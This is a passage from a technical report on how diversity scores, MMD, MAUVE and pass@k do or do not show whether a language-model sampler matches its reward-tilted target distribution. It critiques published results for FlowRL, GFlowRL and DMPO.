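| Distinct-1 | 16/16 = 1 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| Distinct-2 | 12/12 = 1 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Self-BLEU, $n$ up to 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Vendi, word overlap | 4 | 2.56 |

The last row uses Tanimoto similarity between the reviews' words. Every pair of reviews in batch B shares three of its five distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.6 and eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

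A scores as more diverse in all four rows. If the target divides its probability equally among the four complaints, a sampler that only paraphrases the first one misses three quarters of the target and can still get the best possible score. The similarity function causes this error. If two reviews instead have similarity 1 when they make the same complaint and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score is 1 for A and 4 for B.

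### The target does not enter the formula

A second problem, which even a perfect similarity function would not fix, is that these scores do not depend on the target. Each is computed from the sampler's outputs, so for a given batch size its expected value depends only on $q$. Changing $\beta$, the reward or the base model changes the target but not the score of a fixed sampler.

Suppose a target gives complaints about broken products a probability of 0.9 and complaints about the wrong size a probability of 0.1, and the two kinds are equally varied. One sampler reproduces these proportions and another reverses them. Both have the same expected mean distance and Vendi score, and the same mean reward if all the complaints have equal reward. But the second sampler has a total variation distance of 0.8 from the target.

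A sampler can also score higher on diversity while matching the target less well. Raising a sampler's temperature flattens its next-token distributions. We can compute the effect exactly in the sixteen-string example, where we define the diversity score as the average number of bits that differ between two independent draws.

| Sampler | Mean number of differing bits | Total variation from the target |
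|---|---|---|
| Exact sampler | 1.54 | 0 |
| Exact sampler at temperature 2 | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| One-token-ahead sampler | 1.95 | 0.22 |
| Fair coin for every bit | 2.00 | 0.46 |

As the temperature goes to infinity, each of these samplers becomes the fair coin, which has the highest diversity and the worst fit. The one-token-ahead sampler is more diverse than the target, so correcting it must lower its diversity score. Trained models can also spread probability too widely, as the transformers did on artificial languages. When the target is concentrated, a sampler that matches it will have low diversity.

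### Do the scores track diversity?

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested whether the scores measure the variety of what a batch says, without comparing the batch to a target. They produced sets of responses whose diversity they controlled, then computed the rank correlation between each score and the setting they had varied. They used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt.

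In the first test, a language model wrote ten responses at each of 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five responses that differed in content, then picked one of them and rephrased it five times. For example, one rephrased set of answers to a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". A good score should separate the rephrased sets from the sets that differ in content. The human score in the table is the crowdworkers' rating of a set's overall diversity.

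| Score | Temperature: stories | Replies | Prompts | Content: stories | Replies | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human rating | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n scores correlate with temperature more strongly than human diversity ratings do, and much less strongly with diversity of content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes a text's form, not its meaning. Given a story prompt about a fire next door, their model mostly answered "It was a fire" at a temperature of 0.25. At 1.1 it produced endings such as "It turned out to be a mechanic", which is different but hardly a good ending.

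Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, came fairly close to human ratings of content diversity, but part of its success seems to come from differences in wording. When Tevet and Berant tested only sets chosen so that distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity, every neural score did substantially worse. Their pilot studies also showed that people rate a set as less diverse when its quality is low, so they had to tell raters to ignore quality.

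These tests check a score against the number of different ideas in a set of texts. A score could pass them perfectly and still give the same value to a sampler that produces those ideas in the right proportions and one that reverses the proportions.

### Diversity after preference training

Researchers have used these scores to test whether training on human preferences makes language models less varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study by Kirk and colleagues (2023), who trained 7-billion-parameter models to write summaries, some by supervised fine-tuning (imitating examples) and some by PPO. They found that PPO lowered both the n-gram and the embedding diversity of the summaries.

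That result alone doesn't establish mode collapse as this report defines it. The supervised model is usually PPO's base model, and the target may be less diverse than the base model, so a perfect sampler could show the same kind of drop.

Shypula and colleagues raise a different objection to the scores, that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. The researchers therefore count only differences between outputs that meet a quality standard. They took 108 programming problems, removed the goal and kept only a description of the input, and asked models to write any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs are equivalent if they return the same outputs on all the tests, so comparing them requires no embedding. For 100 creative-writing prompts, which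 cannot be tested this way, a language model judged both quality and similarity.

The table compares models trained by reinforcement learning with supervised models from the same families. Each entry is Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the reinforcement-learning models scored higher.

| Score | All programs | Valid programs only | Stories |
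|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity, counting quality | +2.49 | −3.12 | +2.76 |
| N-gram diversity | −1.20 | +0.08 | +3.60 |
| Embedding diversity (stories: judged dissimilarity) | −2.29 | −2.25 | −4.67 |

The same programs can therefore show diversity rising or falling, depending on the measure. Reinforcement learning raised the share of valid programs so much that the models produced more distinct valid programs in total, even though their valid programs repeated each other more often. N-gram diversity fell on code and rose on stories. The middle column comes closest to testing a sampler, because a target that rewards only validity would keep the base model's proportions among valid programs. But developers trained these models on other rewards, and a supervised model is not always the right base for comparison.

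The pairwise version of the semantic score, as printed, is also flawed because it gives a pair of programs the maximum distance if one works and the other crashes. A model that writes the same working program 16 times out of 32 and broken code the other 16 scores $16\times16/496\approx0.52$. A model that divides its attempts equally between two different working programs also scores 0.52, and one that always writes the same working program scores 0. The version for stories multiplies by both quality scores, which avoids this problem.

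### Counting answers that differ in use

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, compare answers by usefulness rather than distance. They count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to sort ten answers to each prompt into classes. These classes are similar to the meaning-equivalence clusters in the previous section. The benchmark has 100 prompts written for it and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT.

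Models from 2024 and early 2025 gave few distinct answers. Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04 classes in ten attempts and GPT-4o averaged 2.88, while the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74. But GPT-4o scored higher than Llama-3.2-1B, 3.27 to 2.81, on a second measure that also weights each new class by its quality.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the 100 test pairs that Zhang and colleagues held out. If it wrongly separated 21% of equivalent pairs, with independent errors, ten equivalent answers would average about 2.1 classes instead of one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 1.76, so the real error rate on such pairs must be lower or the errors must not be independent. Still, an average near 2 doesn't show that a model usually gives two different answers.

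A higher count of different answers isn't always better. One prompt is to roll a 20-sided die, and the intended target is uniform. Ten rolls of a fair die show about 8.0 different numbers on average, and all ten are different only 6.5% of the time. A sampler that always gave ten different numbers would get the top score but fail a test of fairness. Another prompt is to name a capital city in Africa, and we can't judge whether a count is too high or too low until someone specifies how often each city should appear.

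Zhang and colleagues compare the models with eight people who answered each of the 100 written prompts. The eight were the researchers themselves, all at one institution, yet their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. This is evidence that the models don't match a human population, but a reward-tilted target starts from a base model, whose outputs may differ from both the tested models' outputs and people's answers.

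### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied embedding similarity on a larger scale. From a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, the study used 100 and sampled 50 responses to each from every model, at temperature 1 and with the least likely tokens cut off. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among a model's responses to one request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

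Whether 0.8 is high depends on what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of responses to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they caution that this range is a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measures a closer baseline. It takes responses from 43 of the same models and keeps only pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

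The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. So most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 comes from answering the same request in the same language and style. Some of the effect remains, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

Those figures suggest that mean similarity can be a poor indicator of a missing mode. Suppose complaints of the same kind have an average similarity of 0.85 and complaints of different kinds 0.70. In the two-mode example, a correct sampler has a mean similarity of 0.775, and the sampler that drops half the target has 0.85. If the lost mode held only a tenth of the target, the means would be 0.823 and 0.85, a difference that a change in writing style could easily hide.

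Schaeffer and colleagues also show that the scores can move without a clear change in ideas. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, first plainly and then with the instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the embeddings spread over, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas, calculated from a language model's labels for each response, went from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The labels are imperfect evidence too, since the share of responses that the labeller couldn't classify roughly doubled under the strongest rewordings.

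When language models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have collapsed onto one metaphor or may be copying human writing faithfully. They tried to collect human answers as a baseline but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that no existing measure of diversity in meaning has been validated at the scale of current claims.

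### Length, batch size and the embedding model

Distinct-n depends on text length. Adding "Would not buy again" to the end of each review in batch A leaves the four complaints as varied as before, but lowers distinct-1 from 1 to $20/32\approx0.63$. Long texts also repeat common words. Shypula and colleagues use a corrected version that divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected in random text of the same length.

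Embedding scores may also depend on length. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the median response length under the new prompts was 0.74 to 3.01 times the original. Length is unlikely to explain their result, because the prompt with the largest gain in diversity produced the shortest responses. Without a check like this, a difference in embedding scores could be due to length.

The number of outputs affects distinct-1 and the Vendi score for the same reason it affects mode counts. Suppose a sampler picks uniformly among the four texts in batch A. Its average distinct-1 is 0.68 for batches of four and 0.125 for batches of 32, although the sampler hasn't changed. The Vendi score can't exceed the batch size, so ten outputs can't show that a sampler produces twenty different answers. Mean distance over pairs of outputs doesn't have this bias. Shypula and colleagues switched to a pairwise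 score for this reason when they compared sets with different numbers of valid programs.

The choice of embedding model can matter more than the length limit or the batch size. On the prompt-continuation task, Tevet and Berant's three neural scores correlated with content at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.68, and the lowest was barely better than distinct-n. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, two recent embedding models gave consistent results, so the results are not a quirk of one model, but both models could share a weakness. Before comparing two samplers, a tester should therefore fix the length limit, the batch size and the embedding model, and repeat the comparison with a second embedding model.

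### A diversity score as evidence of posterior sampling

Hu and colleagues, whose random-number task measured a KL divergence from a known target, relied on a diversity score when they moved to natural text. They wanted to sample the next sentence $y$ after a prompt from a sharpened version of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

$$\sigma(y)\propto p_0(y)^{1/T},\qquad 0<T<1.$$

This is the same type of target as Power-SMC's, with $\alpha=1/T$, so $\beta=T/(1-T)$. Sharpening whole sentences differs from lowering the temperature token by token, because a likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence.

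They took 1,000 prompts of one to three sentences from web pages and kept 50 for validation. They trained a copy of GPT-2 XL with a GFlowNet objective and drew eight sentences per prompt. They reported the log-probability of the most likely of the eight sentences and the mean cosine distance between the sentences' embeddings. At the lower temperatures, the trained sampler found more likely sentences than diverse beam search, the best baseline on likelihood. When diverse beam search could consider five times as many candidates, the two were comparable in likelihood, but the trained sampler's sentences were notably more diverse, about as diverse as those of the most diverse baseline.

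Hu and colleagues conclude that their method gives a better trade-off between fidelity and diversity. The two numbers support this, but they don't show that the sampler matches $\sigma$. A correct sampler has a particular expected value for each number, and a sampler that exceeds either value in expectation is not sampling from $\sigma$. A sampler that put too much probability on five likely but dissimilar sentences could improve both numbers. The baselines don't help us find the correct values, because beam search looks for probable sentences and doesn't try to sample from $\sigma$.

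Hu and colleagues could have run better tests. Their trained policy can compute $q(y)$ for any sentence, so the constant-log-weight test needs only $\frac1T\log p_0(y)-\log q(y)$ for sentences from the baselines. At some temperatures, they could also have drawn exact samples from the target. For the examples they print, they used $T=0.875$, which means $\beta=7$ and a potential of $p_0(y)^{1/7}$. This potential never exceeds one, so rejection sampling can draw a sentence from GPT-2 XL and keep it with that probability. A sentence with a log-probability of −40 nats would be kept about once in 300 attempts at $T=0.875$, but only about once in $10^{17}$ at $T=0.5$.

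### Comparing with exact target samples

Diversity scores are quick to compute and can catch gross failures. If a sampler returns nearly the same sentence on every draw while the base model's high-reward samples are clearly varied, something is probably wrong, and a simple score is enough to detect it.

A diversity score becomes evidence about fit when the tester also computes it on the same number of exact target samples. In the sixteen-string example, the sampler's average of 1.95 differing bits is too high, because the target's average is 1.54. To see whether a gap could be chance, the tester can pool both batches, split the pool in half at random many times, and count how often the halves' scores differ by at least as much as the original batches' scores. A clear gap in either direction shows a mismatch, but equal scores are only weak evidence of a match, because the sampler that reverses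 the proportions of two complaints would still match the target's score.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) closes that loophole by also comparing texts across the two batches. With a similarity function $k$, sampler outputs $y,y'$ and target samples $z,z'$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

The first term is the sampler's mean similarity, which is all that an embedding diversity score measures. The second is the same for the target, and the third measures the similarity between the two batches. With similarities of 0.85 within a kind of complaint and 0.70 between kinds, the sampler that reverses the 0.9 and 0.1 weights has an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of 0.19, although its first two terms are equal. The sampler that drops half the target in the two-mode example scores 0.075, and one that drops a tenth scores only 0.003.

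If $k$ is the cosine similarity between embeddings of length one, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two average embeddings, so it misses any difference in spread that leaves the average unchanged. With a Gaussian function of the distance between embeddings as $k$, the formula detects any difference between the two distributions of embeddings, given enough samples.

*Precision and recall* separate the two kinds of error. The tester draws a ball around each target sample's embedding that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the target samples. Precision is the share of the sampler's outputs that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the same measure with the roles swapped, so it is the share of target samples that fall inside at least one ball around the sampler's outputs. If the embedding separates the kinds of text cleanly, the sampler that drops a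 mode has a precision of about 1 and a recall of about 0.5, while the half-word-salad sampler has a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of about 1.

These numbers describe which regions each distribution covers, not how much probability it puts in them. Suppose a sampler returns wrong-size complaints 1% of the time instead of 50%. A batch of 1,000 outputs then contains about ten of them. Because these ten are far apart, their balls are large and may cover nearly all the wrong-size complaints in the target sample. Recall could therefore be close to 1 even though the total variation distance is 0.49.

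*MAUVE* does take frequencies into account. It clusters the embeddings of both batches together and records the share of each batch in each cluster, which gives two histograms, $\hat q$ and $\hat\sigma$. Their KL divergence would be infinite if one batch left a cluster empty, so MAUVE compares each histogram with mixtures $m_\lambda=\lambda\hat\sigma+(1-\lambda)\hat q$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It plots the points

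$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\|m_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\sigma\|m_\lambda)}\big)$$

and reports the area under the resulting curve, where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The first coordinate falls when the sampler writes texts that the target rarely contains, and the second falls when it neglects texts that the target favours. Identical histograms give an area of 1. In the two-mode example with one cluster per kind of complaint, the curve passes through $(0.24,\,0.49)$ at $\lambda=0.5$, where a perfect sampler's would pass through $(1,1)$.

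Researchers usually use MAUVE to compare a sampler's outputs with human-written text. A correct sampler for a reward-tilted target can score poorly on this comparison because its base model's text differs from human writing or because the reward is meant to favor different text. MAUVE tests the sampler only when the reference texts are samples from the target $\sigma$.

Even then, all three methods compare only embeddings of the texts. Mapping texts to vectors, or vectors to clusters, can make two distributions look more alike but never less, so a significant difference is real, but the distributions may still differ when the test finds none. For example, a correct solution to a maths problem and a copy with one wrong sign may have almost the same embedding. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the target at $\beta=0.05$ multiplies the base model's probability ratio of the correct solution to the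 incorrect one by about 500 million. A sampler that returned both equally often could still appear to match the target perfectly. For such tasks, the tester can add the final answer or the reward to the features, or run the comparison separately for correct and incorrect texts.

Rare modes also remain hard to detect, and exact samples can take a lot of computation to obtain. In Zhao and colleagues' toxic-story experiment, drawing 1,000 exact samples could take hundreds of millions of attempts. If the sampler can compute $q(y)$, a few exact samples are more informative in the constant-log-weight test than in a comparison between batches. Batch comparisons are more useful for sequential Monte Carlo and other samplers that can't compute $q(y)$.

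## What studies of large language models report

Most experiments described so far used small models or targets with known answers. Since 2025, several groups have trained models with 7 billion parameters or more to match a reward-based distribution, mainly on maths and programming problems. They report higher accuracy and more varied answers than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy and variety can also increase when a sampler moves away from its target, so we need to compare the measured values with those expected under each target.

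### Three methods and the targets they set

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from the GFlowNet loss described in the first section, which trains a policy together with an estimate $\hat Z$ of the partition function. A small three-layer network predicts $\log\hat Z$ from the prompt. The stated target is the reward-tilted one, with $\beta=1/15$ in this report's notation. For each prompt the policy writes eight responses, and the loss on a response of $|y|$ tokens is

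$$\left(\log\hat Z+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}-\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

The loss multiplies this square by an importance weight, which corrects for responses from a slightly older policy. Unlike the original GFlowNet loss, it averages the log-ratio over tokens, which keeps long responses from destabilising training. It also replaces the reward with $\hat r$, the reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

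*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the per-token average but drops the network. It instead estimates $\log Z$ for each prompt by averaging $r(y)/\beta+\log p_0(y)-\log q(y)$ over the group of responses, and it clips unusually large errors. The default is $\beta=1/8$, and the models range from 7 to 235 billion parameters.

Both changes to the loss also change the target. The normalised rewards of correct and wrong responses differ by 2 when half the responses in a group are correct, and by 3.3 when 90% are correct. FlowRL's target therefore shifts as the policy improves, and a tester would have to hold one version of the target fixed before measuring a distance from it.

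The per-token average has a larger effect. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that if every response has $L$ tokens, the loss is zero when $q(y)$ is proportional to $p_0(y)e^{Lr(y)/\beta}$. They call the change mild when lengths are similar. Equal lengths remove the distortion between long and short responses, but the tilt is still $L$ times as strong as in the stated target. At $\beta=1/8$, the stated target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^8\approx3{,}000$. With 1,000-token responses, the distribution that gives zero loss multiplies them by $e^{8000}$.

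When correct answers differ in length, the loss can also change their relative probabilities. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 1,500, and the base model gives them equal probability, 0.1% in total. The reward-tilted target keeps them equally likely, but at zero loss the longer answer is about 158 times as likely as the shorter one. If the base model gave them 50% in total, the longer answer would be only 1.9 times as likely.

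GFlowRL's printed formulas are also inconsistent, because the estimate of $\log Z$ uses whole-response log-probabilities while the loss uses per-token averages. If all responses have the same length, longer than one token, a settled policy can then have zero loss only if it equals the base model, so that $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=0$, and the reward is constant. The code may use per-token averages in both places.

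Li and colleagues, who developed DMPO, object that FlowRL minimises reverse KL and so still tends to miss modes. Their method compares eight responses from the policy with a target defined only on those eight:

$$p(y_i)=\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^8 e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

DMPO's target gives each response a share proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta=1/15$ and no base-model factor. The policy's shares use the same formula, with each response's average log-probability per token in place of $r/\beta$. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the ordinary GRPO loss. All the trained models have 7 billion parameters.

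Li and colleagues describe this loss as an approximation to forward KL, although forward KL averages over samples from the target rather than the policy. In the two-mode example, a group of eight samples has only an eight-in-a-million chance of containing a wrong-size complaint, so the loss would almost never reflect the missing mode. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that the method cannot recover the best solution by itself if a group contains no valid one.

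Contrary to another of their claims, a policy with zero matching loss does not sample responses in proportion to their exponentiated rewards, because the loss uses the average log-probability per token. For two 400-token solutions with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the group target makes the first $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$ times as likely as the second. To match that, the policy's average log-probabilities must differ by 1.5 nats per token, which makes the first whole response $e^{600}$ times as likely as the second.

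### Accuracy

The main maths comparison covers six benchmarks, including AIME competition problems and the MATH-500 set. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 |

(For the larger model, Liu and colleagues' text gives GFlowRL 49.4, but their benchmark scores average to 50.4.)

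The gap between the last two rows may come partly from evaluation settings. Liu and colleagues' numbers for the other four rows match those Zhu and colleagues published, apart from rounding. But Zhu and colleagues list a temperature of 0.6 and keep the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the probability, while Liu and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 and a cut-off of 70%. If Liu and colleagues copied the older results, the comparison mixes results sampled with different settings.

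GFlowRL also trained stably on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had an average maths accuracy of 81.3% before training, 82.4% after GRPO and 83.4% after GFlowRL.

The ranking of methods depends on the set-up. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured an average accuracy of 44.5% for DMPO, 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL. They also tested visual versions of hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, using a quality ratio that compares each solution with one from a standard algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO again scored highest, at 43.1%, but FlowRL (38.9%) was slightly above GRPO (38.4%).

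As Dymetman's toy samplers showed, one sampler can return more valid outputs than another and still be much further from the target. But we can use accuracy to check whether a policy is near its stated target. If the base model solves a problem with probability $a$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the target's accuracy is

$$\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-a+a\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

At GFlowRL's default $\beta=1/8$, the reward-tilted target answers correctly 97% of the time on a problem that the base model solves only 1% of the time. The trained 7B model averaged 41%. It could be near its target only if the base model almost never solved most of the problems that the trained model failed.

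Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model for 100 steps at each of five values of $\beta$, and the results give further evidence of a mismatch. A stronger tilt cannot lower the target's mean reward, because the derivative of the mean reward with respect to $1/\beta$ is the reward's variance.

| $1/\beta$ | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowRL accuracy (%) | 37.9 | 37.2 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 36.4 |

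For a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, the stated target's accuracy rises from 23% at $1/\beta=1$ to 99.7% at $1/\beta=8$. The trained models show no such rise. The per-token loss implies a much stronger tilt, which would give near-perfect accuracy at every setting on any problem the base model can solve at all, but the results don't fit that either. Small differences in the table may be noise, and the cut-off on unlikely tokens changes the distribution being evaluated, but neither seems enough to explain the mismatch.

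When Li and colleagues trained DMPO with its matching loss alone, the quality ratio was 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4%. The full method, which adds GRPO's reward-maximising loss, reached 43.1%. Because of that added loss, the best-performing version has a different optimum from the group target that motivates the method.

### What pass@k measures

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a sampler solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

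$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A tester who has drawn $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, can estimate it without bias as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Benchmarks report the average over problems.

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on $p$, the total probability of a correct answer, and not on how the sampler divides that probability among correct answers. A sampler that can reach only one correct answer can therefore still score well. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, using two methods equally often, and training raises the success rate to 30% but eliminates one of the methods. Pass@16 rises from 81% to 99.7%, even though the sampler has lost half the target's correct answers.

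Across several problems, pass@k also depends on how the successes are spread among them. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average accuracy of 50% and a pass@16 of nearly 100%. A model that always solves one and never solves the other has the same average accuracy, but its pass@16 is 50%. A high pass@k can therefore rule out this all-or-nothing behaviour, but it does not measure whether the sampler reaches different correct solutions to the same problem.

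The two studies report both measures on LiveCodeBench, a set of 279 programming problems, for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows pass@16 as a number of problems.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 49.5 | 138 |
| PPO | 35.1 | 54.5 | 152 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 52.3 | 146 |
| FlowRL | 37.4 | 56.3 | 157 |
| GFlowRL | 38.6 | 58.1 | 162 |

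FlowRL solved 11 more problems than GRPO, which is useful in practice. But pass@16 exceeds average accuracy by 18.8 to 19.6 points in every row, so the gains in pass@16 and accuracy are about the same size. The results don't clearly show that distribution matching makes repeated attempts more varied.

Liu and colleagues also compared a 14B GFlowRL model with DeepCoder, a model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. Of 408 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder missed in 16 attempts, and DeepCoder solved two that GFlowRL missed. GFlowRL covers more of the benchmark, but to measure coverage of a target, we would need to know how often each model gives each solution to the same problem.

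Li and colleagues use a related test as evidence that DMPO avoids mode collapse. They draw up to 16 solutions per problem and record how often at least one is valid, as well as the quality ratio. As the number of solutions goes from 1 to 16, DMPO's success rate rises from 57.7% to 97.9% and its quality ratio from 25.9% to 58.3%. GRPO's success rate rises from 54.7% to 96.0%, and its quality ratio levels off at 51.9%. (DMPO's quality ratio for one sample is well below the 43.1% in the main comparison, a difference the paper does not explain.)

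GRPO's success rate is 41 percentage points higher with 16 attempts per problem than with one. If it always gave the same solution to a given problem, the extra attempts would not help. It therefore produces both valid and invalid solutions to at least about 41% of the problems, which contradicts their argument that its quality levels off because it keeps returning essentially the same solution.

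DMPO's larger rise in quality suggests that its good solutions vary more, but variation in quality alone can raise such a score. Suppose a sampler returns a solution of quality 0.2 nine times out of ten and one of quality 0.8 the rest of the time. Its single solutions average 0.26, but its best of 16 averages 0.69, higher than for a sampler that always returns 0.6. The test does not measure whether either sampler returns its solutions in the right proportions.

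### Judged diversity and a toy target

The evidence that FlowRL and GFlowRL produce varied solutions to maths problems comes mainly from a language model judge, which reads 16 attempts at a problem and scores their variety from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that at least 14 attempts use essentially the same approach, and 5 means that no approach appears more than three times. Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL's score on AIME problems was nearly double that of PPO, the best of the other methods. Liu and colleagues report scores of 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

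These gaps are probably real. Liu and colleagues compare GFlowRL's 2.7-point lead over GRPO with a judge variance of 0.53. The standard deviation, about 0.73, is a better comparison because it is in points, and the lead is still 3.7 times as large.

But a higher score can mean a worse fit. If the base model uses one approach for 90% of its correct solutions, the target keeps that proportion when every reward is either 1 or 0. In 79% of batches of 16 correct solutions, a perfect sampler would use that approach at least 14 times and score 1. The judge is also instructed to count the approaches in wrong attempts. Comparing a trained model's score with the score of the base model's correct solutions would be more informative than comparing it with the scores of other trained models.

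Zhu and colleagues also compare one GRPO response and one FlowRL response to a geometry problem. The GRPO response applies the same inequality three times without making progress, while the FlowRL response assumes that two sides of a box are equal, solves a cubic equation and finds the answer. This comparison shows less repetition within the FlowRL response, but it doesn't measure how much FlowRL's responses differ from each other.

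Li and colleagues designed DMPO to preserve variety, but its policy had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, which they attribute to more confident reasoning. Huang and colleagues' decomposition of entropy shows that a drop can come from fewer wrong answers, so the lower entropy does not establish whether DMPO's policy lost correct ones.

Liu and colleagues compare samplers on a toy problem with a known target, a mixture of three Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions. After 100 training steps, GRPO fitted the target best. After 500, it had concentrated on one of the three modes, while GFlowRL spread its samples over several. FlowRL's samples were still close to uniform, so they were diverse but matched the target poorly. The comparison is presented as plots. The results give some support to GFlowRL's training method, but a three-part mixture is much easier to explore than the possible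 solutions to a maths problem, and Liu and colleagues did not test the language models themselves this way.

FlowRL's opening figure also shows a low KL divergence for FlowRL and a higher one for GRPO. The paper does not describe how these values were obtained or connect them to the trained language models.

### Why a random partition function trained just as well

Liu and colleagues tested whether FlowRL's partition network was useful by replacing its output with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, similar to the values the network had produced. Average accuracy on the maths benchmarks was 36.2% with the random numbers and 35.6% with the network. They conclude that the learned partition function offers almost no benefit.

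That conclusion comes from the 7B model. On the 32B model, the random version scored 44.7% and the learned version 48.4%. The random version was better on two of the six benchmarks and much worse on three others, including MATH-500, where it scored 72.9% and the learned version scored 80.8%.

The training objective explains why the network might matter so little. In the gradient that Zhu and colleagues derive, $\log\hat Z$ multiplies $\nabla\log q(y)$. For responses drawn from the current policy,

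$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log\hat Z\,\nabla\log q(y)]=\log\hat Z\,\nabla\sum_y q(y)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Any value of $\log\hat Z$ that doesn't depend on the response drops out on average and only adds noise. With per-token averages or responses from an older policy, the cancellation is no longer exact.

The normalised rewards leave the network even less to learn, because they average to zero within each group. The value of $\log\hat Z$ that best fits the policy's own responses is therefore close to zero for every prompt, as long as the policy's log-probabilities per token stay close to the base model's. The random noise is also small, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 15 for the reward term in the loss at $\beta=1/15$.

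However, one substitute, which Liu and colleagues call ConstantLogZ, did not work and reached only 25.3% with the 7B model. A constant should add less noise than a random number, so the variants probably differ in more than how they handle $\log Z$.

The network made training unstable. In a public log of a FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, while with GFlowRL it never exceeded 6.2. This is a good reason to remove the network, but stable gradients and higher accuracy are weak evidence of how close the policy is to its target. A policy can learn the right probability ratios even if $Z$ is unknown, and it can miss a mode whether $\hat Z$ is learned, random or averaged over a group.

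GFlowRL's group average cannot reveal such a mode either. Without the per-token averaging, its expected value is $\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)$, the ELBO from the section on importance weights. In the two-mode example, a typical group has an average of $\log Z-0.69$ and a loss of zero.

An independent estimate of $Z$ would make the loss more informative. When the reward is 1 or 0,

$$Z=1-a+a\,e^{1/\beta},$$

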